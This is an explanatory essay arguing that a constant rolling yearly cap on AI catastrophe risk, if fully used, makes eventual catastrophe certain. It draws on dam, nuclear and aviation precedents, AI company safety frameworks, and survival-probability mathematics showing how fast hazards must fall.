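# Why a constant rolling limit on AI risk implies eventual catastrophe

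## What a rolling limit on AI catastrophe risk is

A rolling limit on AI catastrophe risk is a cap on the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe in any period of a given length, such as twelve months. The period moves forward continuously under the same cap, with no end date. Regulators and owners of aircraft, nuclear reactors and dams have used similar targets for decades, stated per year or per hour of use, and some researchers want AI developers to adopt them too. But if developers use the full allowance every year, forever, the chance that humanity survives indefinitely falls to zero, however small the yearly figure.

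### The terms and a small example

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a society, a regulator or a company is prepared to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing it as probability times severity per unit of time. The unit of time matters because a limit of 0.1% a year allows far more risk than a limit of 0.1% a century.

Hazard is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given that none has happened earlier. A hazard of 0.1% in the year 2100 means that if humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the chance of one that year is one in a thousand. A terminal catastrophe is one that can happen only once, because it ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects.

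Suppose a rolling limit allows all developers combined to run at most a 0.1% risk of terminal catastrophe in any twelve months. In March they run a 0.06% risk by training and releasing a new system, and no catastrophe follows. They then have 0.04% left until the following March, when the earlier 0.06% drops out of the count and becomes available again. A cap on each calendar year would be looser, since developers could run a 0.1% risk in December and another 0.1% in January. If the limit applied separately to each of ten developers, the total risk could reach about 1% a year.

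A fixed window caps risk between two set dates, say 0.1% from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036, and allows no risk in later years unless someone makes a new decision. A lifetime cap, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's finite risk budget, limits cumulative risk over all future time. Developers who ran a risk of 0.1% a year would reach a lifetime cap of 1% in about ten years. They could continue at that rate forever under the rolling limit, because it no longer counts risk that humanity has already run and survived.

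### Where the yearly form comes from

Dams clearly show why engineers state risk per year. The Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency, is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes in the western states whose failure could do serious harm. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) explain that analysts write each way a dam could fail as a chain of events. They multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of each later one, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chain usually starts with a load such as high water, and engineers commonly state loads as yearly chances, so the product is also a yearly chance. Suppose a flood of a certain height has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in any year, and a 1 in 20 chance of breaching the dam if it does. The annualized failure probability is then 1 in 20,000. If the breach would kill 40 people, the annualized life loss is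 40 divided by 20,000, or 0.002 deaths a year.

Nuclear regulators measure accident risk per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that the likelihood of a large-scale core melt should normally stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. According to the commission's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners left that number out of their final policy statement in 1986 but kept limits on harm to people near a plant. For instance, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. In 1990 the commissioners restored the 1 in 10,000 figure, this time for core damage, and called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations. They also told their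 staff not to impose such figures as requirements, so a plant does not need to meet the benchmark to hold a licence.

Aviation measures risk per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set a target for catastrophic failures, meaning those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Campos and colleagues, citing the FAA's 1988 guidance, give the target as less than one per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, and gives each a hundredth of the allowance. In August 2024 the FAA replaced the 1988 guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which, like the earlier version, is one acceptable means of showing compliance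 and does not have the force of law.

A regulator could divide an AI limit in the same way. With a total of 0.1% a year and ten developers, equal shares would be 0.01% each. Most industrial limits instead apply to one reactor, one dam or one hour of flight, so the total risk to the public grows with the number of reactors, dams and flight hours. The Bureau of Reclamation assesses each facility separately, even where a city stands below dams on two forks of a river. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, describes a similar gap for AI, in that scholars discuss how individual companies manage risk while society is accepting risk from all of them collectively. The gap is worse for a terminal catastrophe, because humanity would end whichever developer caused it, and so only the total risk from all developers measures how much danger people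 are in.

### Accidents that a society survives

At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 400 reactors should expect 0.04 core-damage accidents a year, or one every 25 years. Core damage does not always cause a disaster outside the plant. The 1986 policy statement also proposed a guideline of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity. At that limit, the same fleet should expect one large release every 2,500 years. The country would survive either kind of accident, so investigators could find the cause and regulators could tighten the rules for the other 399 reactors.

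Much of the safety regulation now in force grew this way. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the commission's advisory committee to recommend numerical safety goals within weeks, and the President's inquiry asked the commission to explain its safety philosophy. Congress has often turned to dam safety after a failure or near failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2019) cites the near failure of the spillway at California's Oroville Dam in 2017 as a recent case. The FAA issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule on how manufacturers assess aircraft systems, partly to reduce the risks behind past accidents and incidents in service.

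Past failures also supply the data for risk estimates. The Bureau of Reclamation uses roughly 60 historical cases spanning a century to estimate how many people a flood would kill. A run of accidents can show that an estimate is wrong. If 400 reactors each held their risk of core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year, we would expect 0.4 such accidents in a decade. If three happened, few engineers would still believe the figure.

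So a constant yearly limit works fairly well for accidents of this sort, because in practice people tighten it over time. The limit describes a rate of loss that society can bear for now, and people respond to the losses by reducing that rate. An average such as "one every 25 years" also has its ordinary meaning for these accidents, because over a long enough time people would see several and could measure the gaps between them.

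Regulators cannot learn from a terminal catastrophe, because the first one would leave no one to tighten the rules, or leave survivors whose prospects no rule can restore. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI harms that are irreversible or global in scale, which would remove the feedback that other industries used to improve. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If the true hazard were 1% a year, humanity would have about an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 98%. We could therefore learn little from twenty years without a catastrophe about which hazard was the true one, even though one is ten times the other.

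Smaller incidents may fill some of the gap. Caputo and colleagues expect this in cybersecurity, where attackers with AI will exploit weak systems before they can break into hardened ones, and existing channels for reporting incidents will pick up many of the early attacks. Those attacks would be practical tests of how the danger is changing. This argument works well for cyberattacks but less well for loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals contrary to what its designers or users intend. Caputo and colleagues consider the severity of such cases hard even to estimate because the outcomes vary so widely. A mild case also may not come before a terminal one.

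*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five established industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure. Aircraft rules, for example, include a no-single-failure requirement. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can yet offer strong guarantees of this kind for AI, because current models are produced by an opaque optimization process and no one specifies their parts by hand. For now, then, AI safety would have to depend more on a probability limit than aircraft safety does.

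### Where AI practice stands

In late 2026, a rolling limit on AI catastrophe is mainly a proposal and a way of thinking about risk. The clearest yearly figure for AI is an illustration by Campos and colleagues, who suggest no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, society would expect one such attack a decade, a serious loss but one a country can repair. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the actual limit through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation.

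Their scheme would turn the number into working rules with two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking task. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. A company that sets both thresholds has therefore accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has worked out what that level is.

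Other proposals leave the time period open. Caputo and colleagues favour tiers of risk based on expected harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but they attach no period to either figure, so the 1% could be a lifetime cap for one system or an allowance that renews every year. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. They leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers.

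Numbers are scarce partly because nobody knows how to measure the risk well. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies might underestimate their risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey separates risk thresholds, which concern the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a developer can run a test and read the score. But the score is only one input to an estimate of risk, as Touzet and colleagues point out. The harm also depends on who uses the model, against what target and by what route.

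Companies mostly use capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for handling catastrophic risk, against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the rest were under 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a product of probability and severity. Some did quantify the harm. xAI specified more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI specified thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for its thresholds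 for misaligned models, which it called exploratory.

SaferAI researchers wrote much of the framework by Campos and colleagues that served as the benchmark for these scores, so a low score partly reflects a company's distance from SaferAI's own ideal. The scores also cover only published documents, not what the companies do internally. However, the missing probabilities do not depend on the scoring scheme, since anyone can look for them in the documents.

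The other common substitute is comparison with a baseline. Meta's commitment to stop development applies to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it compares a model with what is already possible without it. Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses on marginal risk. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already built a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own addition to the danger would be small, and it might then lower the safeguards it required of itself. This reasoning has some force for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. It looks weaker for loss of control, because each additional powerful system could itself go wrong. In both cases, the clause makes a company's standard depend on what its competitors do, and if every company reasons this way, their combined risk lacks the ceiling that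 a rolling limit summed over developers would provide.

The assessment covers the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and some have changed since; Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026. The law does not set a yearly probability limit. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but developers write the frameworks themselves, and a developer that states no yearly probability has none to breach. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), a stage-by-stage review of the field, still lists setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept among the areas with unresolved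 problems.

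## What a constant yearly risk does to long-run survival

Suppose governments agreed on a yearly limit on the risk of terminal catastrophe, and developers reached that limit every year. The yearly risk would then be constant, and the chance of surviving a given number of years would be the chance of surviving one year raised to the power of that number.

### From one year to many

Let p be the yearly hazard as a fraction, so that 0.1% is 0.001. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − p. To get through two years, it must survive the first and then survive the second, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n years the survival probability is

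S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

We can multiply in this way because each year's hazard is conditional on humanity having survived until then. If the hazard varies from year to year, each year has its own factor. *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (Wang and Lu, 2026) gives the probability of survival as the product of 1 − h over all the periods so far, where h is the hazard in each period.

With a constant hazard, S(n) goes to zero for any p above zero. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is below −p, so S(n) is below exp(−pn), which goes to zero as n grows. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival drops below one in a million after about 13,800 years. At a hazard of one in a million a year, this takes about 13.8 million years. To survive forever, humanity would have to survive the first n years for every n, so its chance of surviving forever is no larger than S(n) for any n, and must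 be zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) draws the same conclusion for anything whose destruction is permanent, from a civilization to the data on a hard drive.

Some chance of survival remains at every finite date, so the result does not give a date by which the catastrophe must have happened. At a risk of 1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

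Real risk does not arrive in yearly lumps, so it helps to have a version for continuous time. Divide each year into k equal slices and give each slice a hazard of h/k. After t years there have been kt slices, and the survival probability is 1 − h/k multiplied by itself kt times. As the slices get thinner, this approaches

S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here h is a rate per year, which gives a yearly probability of 1 − exp(−h), so a yearly probability of 1% corresponds to a rate of 1.005%. For risks this small, the rate and the probability are nearly the same.

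*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) covers how a learning system should value a reward that might become unavailable before it arrives, which is mathematically the same problem as survival under a hazard that changes over time. The probability of surviving to time t is exp(−A), where A is the area under the hazard curve up to t. With a constant hazard h, the area is ht, which grows without limit, so the probability of survival goes to zero. It can stay above zero only if the total area is finite, which requires the hazard to fall fast enough.

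In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies the constant-hazard formula to AI. In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly risk of ending humanity. If people run it for 40 years at a risk of 1% a year, consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of survival is exp(−0.4), or 67%. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", so the 67% is only an illustration.

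### The average wait and the median

The expected time to catastrophe is the average waiting time over all the ways the future could go. Count a catastrophe in the nth year as a wait of n years. Humanity certainly enters the first year. It enters the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The average number of years it enters is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

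At a risk of 0.1% a year, the expected time until catastrophe is 1,000 years. The continuous formula, 1/h, gives about half a year less because it does not round the date of the catastrophe up to the end of the year.

The median is the time by which catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2 gives n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p)). For small risks this is about 0.693/p, or roughly 69% of the mean.

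| Yearly risk | Survival, 100 years | Survival, 1,000 years | Survival, 10,000 years | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.0043% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 69 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% | 693 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 6,931 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 693,147 | 1,000,000 |

The mean time to catastrophe is longer than the median because a few very long futures pull the average up. In about 63% of futures, the catastrophe comes before the mean. An expected time of 1,000 years is therefore easy to misread as meaning about 1,000 safe years. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 1% within about ten years and 10% within about 105.

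Cutting the hazard by a factor of ten makes the waiting times about ten times as long, but the benefit looks small at first. Over a century, the chance of survival is 99.0% with a hazard of 0.01% a year and 90.5% with a hazard of 0.1%. Over a thousand years, the figures are 90.5% and 36.8%, and over ten thousand years, survival is about 8,000 times as likely with the lower hazard. *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (2008) applies the same formula to animal species, deriving yearly survival from the mean time to extinction. It notes that, in stable conditions, the plan that gives a species the better chance of survival over one period also does so over any other. The same is true of two constant levels of AI risk. A regulator who looked only at the next century would rank them correctly but badly underestimate how much the choice affects long-run survival.

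Writers on nuclear war have used this arithmetic for years. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that if nuclear deterrence failed at a rate of 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war during an 85-year life. The formula gives a chance of about 57%. Hellman would consider a failure rate of 1 in 100 million a year acceptable, which is similar to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war over the same lifetime is less than one in a million.

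The average can also help check whether a yearly estimate is believable. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman rejects 0.1% a year as too low for nuclear deterrence, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before we should expect them to destroy civilization. Over that time, he would expect around ten crises comparable to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a hundred lesser ones. This check assumes that the risk stays roughly constant for a millennium, and Hellman notes that it may change.

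The Federation of American Scientists' *acceptable nuclear risks* starts instead from a criterion in a 1957 report from Sandia, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. By that criterion, an acceptable risk of full-scale nuclear war would be about 0.0005% a year, which the paper converts to a "time horizon" of 200,000 years. The paper's preliminary estimate of the actual risk is at least 100 and possibly 1,000 times higher, which would shorten the horizon to between 200 and 2,000 years. Each horizon is the mean time to war, so the chance of war before it ends is again about 63%.

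Over very long periods, even small constant risks leave almost no chance of survival. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a model in which humanity faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction every year, forever, for practically assuming that a long-lived, technologically advanced civilization is impossible. In that model, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. The objection is a fair warning to modellers, because a constant hazard is a strong assumption that can look like a neutral default, but it does not establish whether the hazard will fall.

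We can also use the formula to find the constant hazard needed for a given chance of survival. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a hazard of about 1 in 9.5 million a year, or 1 in 95,000 a century. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, according to a summary of it. If humanity is to last a very long time, even a small reduction in cumulative risk requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

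### Why safe years do not change the wait

Imagine that humanity faces a hazard of 0.1% a year and gets through 500 years. The chance of surviving another n years is the chance of surviving 500 + n years divided by the chance of surviving the first 500:

S(500 + n) / S(500) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of surviving another n years is always the same as the chance of surviving n years from the start. If no catastrophe has happened by year 500, the expected wait is still 1,000 years, so the expected date of catastrophe has moved from year 1,000 to year 1,500. Mathematicians call this property memorylessness. Schultheis and colleagues note that the exponential is the only continuous survival curve that has it.

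The yearly risk is the same in year 500 as in year one, so the later date does not mean that the world has become safer. At the start, humanity had a 22.3% chance of reaching year 1,500. For people alive in year 500, the chance is 36.8% because humanity has already survived the first 500 years.

Radioactive atoms have a constant chance of decaying in any given period, which is why physicists can describe them by a half-life. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), explains that the half-life is the median remaining lifespan from any starting time. He was studying how often AI agents complete long software tasks, and a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task roughly fitted the data. His rule of thumb that doubling the length of time squares the chance of success also applies to surviving catastrophe. At a risk of 0.1% a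 year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving one century, an 81.9% chance of surviving two and a 67.0% chance of surviving four.

Many real hazards change over time. Machines become more likely to fail as they wear, and people may become safer as they learn from experience. Even if the true hazard stays the same, when nobody knows what it is, a run of safe years is some evidence that it is low, so a sensible observer would expect a longer wait for catastrophe than before. A fully used rolling limit, however, keeps the hazard constant on average, because it allows the same risk in year 500 as in year one, whatever risk humanity ran in between.

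The consequence of memorylessness depends on whether people can start again after a catastrophe. Wang and Lu study a task that restarts from nothing after each catastrophe. The average time to finish is (1 − s)/(qs), where q is the hazard at each step and s is the chance that a single attempt gets to the end. If a project needs 1,000 uninterrupted years and faces a hazard of 0.1% a year, a society that could always restart would be certain to finish eventually, and would take about 1,720 years on average. After a terminal catastrophe there is no second attempt, so the chance of ever finishing is 36.8%, the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years.

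### A cap is different from a floor

So far we have assumed that the hazard is exactly p every year. A limit only caps the hazard at p. A hazard floor is a level the hazard never falls below. A cap sets a minimum on the expected time to catastrophe, while a floor sets a maximum.

The sum that gave 1/p for a constant hazard has a general form. Whatever the hazard does, the expected time is

S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …

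If the hazard is never above p, each term is at least as large as it would be at a constant p, so the expected time is at least 1/p. If the hazard is never below p, each term is at most that large, so the expected time is at most 1/p. The second bound holds even if the hazard depends on past events, provided that the chance of catastrophe in the next year is at least p in every possible situation. Statisticians call this sort of comparison the hazard rate order. *Compound geometric approximation under a failure rate constraint* (2015) defines one waiting time as smaller than another in this order if its failure rate is at least as high at every step.

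If the risk of catastrophe is capped at 0.1% a year, the expected time to catastrophe is at least 1,000 years and the chance of surviving a century is at least 90.5%. Both figures could be higher, because developers can comply with the cap by running less risk than it allows. A constant risk of 0.05% a year would give an expected time of 2,000 years. If developers ran a 0.1% yearly risk for 75 years and then reduced it to zero, humanity would have a 92.8% chance of never suffering the catastrophe, and the expected time would be infinite.

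A rolling limit therefore makes catastrophe certain only if developers keep using the allowance or the hazard stays above some positive level for another reason. In an example from Jones's model, people use AI for 40 years at a 1% yearly risk and then stop adding to that risk, so their chance of survival stays at 67%.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) also proposes a cap, using a system that monitors a deployed AI and adjusts its use of data, hardware and models to keep expected harm within a budget. The budget is meant to cover many kinds of harm, in areas such as healthcare and transport. If it instead counted only terminal catastrophe and were stated as a yearly probability, an AI system could stay within it every year and either never cause a catastrophe or be certain to cause one eventually, depending on how much of the budget it used over time.

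Developers would plausibly use most of their risk allowance, because safeguards cost money and can delay a release, and a rule that permits a 0.1% risk gives a company no legal reason to pay to reduce it to 0.05%. But they may not use all of it, since companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the lives of their own staff.

The argument also doesn't require developers to use the full limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and developers can cut the hazard to as little as one in a million, a thousand times lower, but never further. Catastrophe is still certain in the long run, and the expected time to catastrophe is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years, depending on where the hazard lies between the floor and the limit. Even if the hazard were zero in most years but reached 0.1% in one year of every century, the probability of survival would shrink by at least 0.1%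 a century. It would still go to zero, with an expected time of at most about 100,000 years.

Eubanks uses computer backups to show how a floor on yearly risk can defeat an otherwise good safety plan. Suppose someone keeps copies of data on separate drives, adds another drive every year and replaces any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the chance of losing every copy in the same year keeps shrinking, and the data may last forever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance ε of an event that destroys all the drives at once, such as a comet strike, the chance that the data survives n years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero however many drives there are. The same would be true of layered protections against an AI catastrophe if a single event could defeat all of them and its yearly chance never fell.

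A yearly risk that varies below a cap still makes eventual catastrophe certain if it never falls below some fixed level above zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the risk of extinction from AI rises towards a ceiling as the economy grows. The hazard is m(1 − exp(−ζ(C − 1))), where m is the ceiling, C is consumption and ζ sets how quickly the hazard approaches the ceiling. If m is 0.1% a year, the expected time to catastrophe is at least 1,000 years. Once consumption has grown enough to bring the hazard to half its ceiling, the hazard stays at or above 0.05% a year as long as consumption does not fall again, so the expected wait from then on is at most 2,000 years.

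The same work considers a hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, this hazard rises by the same amount every year. Suppose it starts at zero and reaches 0.1% a year after a century. The cumulative hazard then grows with the square of time and reaches 5 after 1,000 years, so the chance of surviving that long is exp(−5), or 0.7%, compared with 36.8% at a constant 0.1%. Such a hazard would eventually exceed any fixed yearly limit, so society would have to reduce the risk or stop the activity that produces it.

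### A limit of 1% in any ten years

If developers use all of a rolling limit of 1% in any ten years and spread the risk evenly, the chance of surviving each year, raised to the tenth power, must equal 99%. The yearly risk is then about 0.1005%. This is slightly more than a tenth of 1%, because ten yearly risks of 0.1% give a cumulative risk of only 0.9955%. The total falls short of 1% because there is a small chance that the catastrophe has already happened before the later years. At 0.1005% a year, the expected time to catastrophe is about 995 years and the median is about 690.

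Developers do not have to spread the risk evenly. They could take the whole 1% risk in January 2027, for example by releasing one dangerous system, and then take no risk until January 2037. If they use the full limit in every ten-year period, the pattern of the first ten years must repeat. Each time the period moves forward by a year, it drops its oldest year and adds a new one, so the total stays at exactly 1% only if the new year carries the same risk as the dropped one.

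Suppose regulators instead set a fixed ten-year window from the start of 2027, with a 1% allowance, and renew it each time it ends. As with calendar-year caps, developers could use one full allowance in the month before a renewal and the next in the month after. Cumulative risk over those two months would be 1.99%, which the rolling limit forbids.

Preventing such bunching has some practical value, because a longer gap between large risks gives people more time to study what happened and improve their safeguards. A one-year limit would force developers to spread the risk more thinly still, since they could never take more than about a tenth of the ten-year allowance in any one year.

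But bunching makes almost no difference to long-run survival. A period of 1,000 years contains 100 consecutive ten-year periods. Under the rolling limit, each carries at most a 1% risk, so the chance of survival is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, and it is exactly that if developers use the full allowance. Fixed windows give the same 36.6% if the 1,000 years begin at the start of a window. If they begin partway through one, they overlap 101 windows, and the chance of survival can be as low as 36.2%. However long the period, fixed windows can add at most one extra allowance. If developers keep using the full allowance, the chance of survival falls by an average of 1% per decade under either rule and approaches zero.

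With fixed windows, long-run survival depends on whether regulators renew them. If regulators let the first window close and allowed no further risk, humanity would have a 99% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If they renewed it nine times and developers used every allowance, the chance of reaching the end of 2126 without catastrophe would be 90.4%. Each renewal would be a separate decision to accept a 1% risk for ten years, and the officials making it might never consider the longer future. If their successors kept renewing it forever, and developers kept using every allowance, eventual catastrophe would be as certain as under a permanent rolling limit.

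## How fast the risk must fall for survival to remain possible

Humanity can survive forever only if the yearly hazard falls towards zero, because any hazard that stays above a fixed positive level makes catastrophe certain in the end. But a hazard that falls towards zero too slowly also makes catastrophe certain. Permanent survival remains possible if and only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number.

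### The finite-sum condition

Let hₙ be the hazard in year n, and assume that every hₙ is below 1, since a hazard of 1 in any year would rule out survival. The chance of surviving forever is above zero if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite, and zero if the sum is infinite. This is the year-by-year version of the condition on the area under the hazard curve.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most exp(−h). The chance of surviving n years is therefore at most exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)), which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit.

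Now suppose that the sum of the yearly hazards is finite. The chance that the catastrophe comes in a given year is the hazard for that year times the chance of surviving until then, so it is no more than the hazard. The chance of catastrophe over any stretch of years is therefore no more than the sum of the hazards in that stretch. Because the whole sum is finite, the hazards after some year N add up to less than 1/2. If humanity survives through year N, it has at least a 50% chance of surviving forever. The chance of surviving through year N is the product of N yearly survival chances, all above zero, so it is above zero too, and so is the chance of surviving forever.

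The two halves of the proof also give a quick estimate. If the yearly hazards add up to H, the chance of surviving forever is between 1 − H and exp(−H). For a total of 10%, that is between 90% and 90.5%. When H is small, we can use it as an estimate of the cumulative risk, which it slightly overstates.

The condition is not met if dangerous events become rarer but no less dangerous. If the risk were 1% in year 10, year 100, year 1,000 and so on, and zero in every other year, the average risk per year would approach zero, but the sum of the risks would be infinite. If each new generation of AI systems carried a 1% risk of terminal catastrophe and developers never stopped releasing new ones, longer gaps between releases would only postpone the catastrophe. The chance of survival would be about 50% after 69 releases, however long they took.

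### Three falling hazards

Ord gives an example of a hazard that falls fast enough in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. If humanity held the risk at 1% a century, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord points out is only 5% of the time it has survived so far. Suppose that it instead cut the risk by a tenth in each successive century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. Each hazard is 0.9 times the one before, so the sum is 1% divided by 1 − 0.9, or 10%. The chance of surviving forever is

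0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.46%

About half of the total risk falls in the first seven centuries. If humanity survived those, its chance of surviving forever would rise to about 95.3%. Under a constant hazard, surviving any number of centuries would not improve its chances afterward.

Eubanks measures such sequences by their "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's hazard that would carry as much risk as the whole infinite future. For Ord's sequence, which runs in centuries, the figure is about ten centuries. An endless future with this falling hazard is therefore about as dangerous as a thousand years at a constant 1% a century.

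Suppose the hazard falls faster and is 1%/t² in year t. It is 1% in the first year, 0.25% in the second and 0.01% in the tenth. The sum of 1/t² over all years is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the hazards add up to about 1.645%. The chance of surviving forever is about 98.4%, and the first ten years account for 94% of the total risk.

Suppose instead that the hazard in year t is 1%/t. It is still 1% in the first year, and it falls to 0.1% in the tenth and 0.01% in the hundredth, but the sum of the hazards is now infinite. Years 5 to 8 contain four hazards of at least 1%/8 each, so they add at least 0.5% to the sum. Years 9 to 16 contain eight hazards of at least 1%/16 each, which also add at least 0.5%. Every further doubling of the number of years adds at least another 0.5%, so the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

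Catastrophe may still take an extremely long time. Each doubling of the time elapsed reduces the chance of survival by about 0.7% of its current value. The chance is 94.9% after a century, 86.6% after a million years and 80.8% after a billion. It takes about 100 doublings to halve the chance, which is 2¹⁰⁰ years, or roughly 10³⁰. The chance falls to 10% after about 10¹⁰⁰ years.

The expected time to catastrophe in this case is infinite, because the chance of surviving n years is roughly n^(−0.01), which falls too slowly for its sum over all n to be finite. But that chance still falls to zero as n grows, so an infinite expected time does not imply any chance of surviving forever.

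The expected time is also infinite when the hazard is 1%/t², so in ordinary arithmetic it is no different from the expected time under 1%/t. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes comparing such infinities using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite quantities of many sizes. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. Applied to waiting times, his method gives an expected time of about 0.984ω for the 1%/t² hazard and about ω^0.99 for the 1%/t hazard, which is an infinitely small fraction of the first. It is simpler, though, to compare AI policies by the chance of surviving to a given date, or forever.

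A hazard proportional to 1/t also appears in *Lindy's law*, the observation that the longer things such as technologies have lasted, the longer they tend to continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to signals from alien technology. If the expected remaining life is always a times the current age, the hazard is (1 + a)/a divided by the age. With a = 1, a technology that has lasted 100 years has a hazard of 2% a year and an expected 100 years left. If it reaches 1,000 years, its hazard is 0.2% a year and it has an expected 1,000 years left. But its chance of reaching twice its current age is always one in four, so it is certain to end eventually. Similarly, evidence that an AI catastrophe becomes less likely with every safe decade would not be enough to show that humanity could avoid one forever.

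Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that if the hazard at time t is proportional to 1/t^α, indefinite survival is possible only when α is above 1. The chance of surviving forever falls gradually to zero as α approaches 1. With a first-year hazard of 1%, that chance is 98.4% for α = 2, about 90% for α = 1.1 and about 37% for α = 1.01.

### Cutting the risk by a constant proportion

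Political scientists and mathematicians studied the same question about nuclear war during the Cold War. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) assumes that the yearly probability of war falls by some proportion each year after the first. If that proportion is constant, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting figure. The probability that war ever happens goes to 1 if the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate.

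The first result follows from the finite-sum condition. If the hazard starts at p and each year's hazard is r times the previous year's, the hazards sum to p/(1 − r), which is finite for any r below 1. The table gives the probability that the catastrophe ever happens for several starting hazards and yearly cuts.

| Yearly cut in the hazard | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
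| None | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| 1% | 99.997% | 63.3% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 64.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
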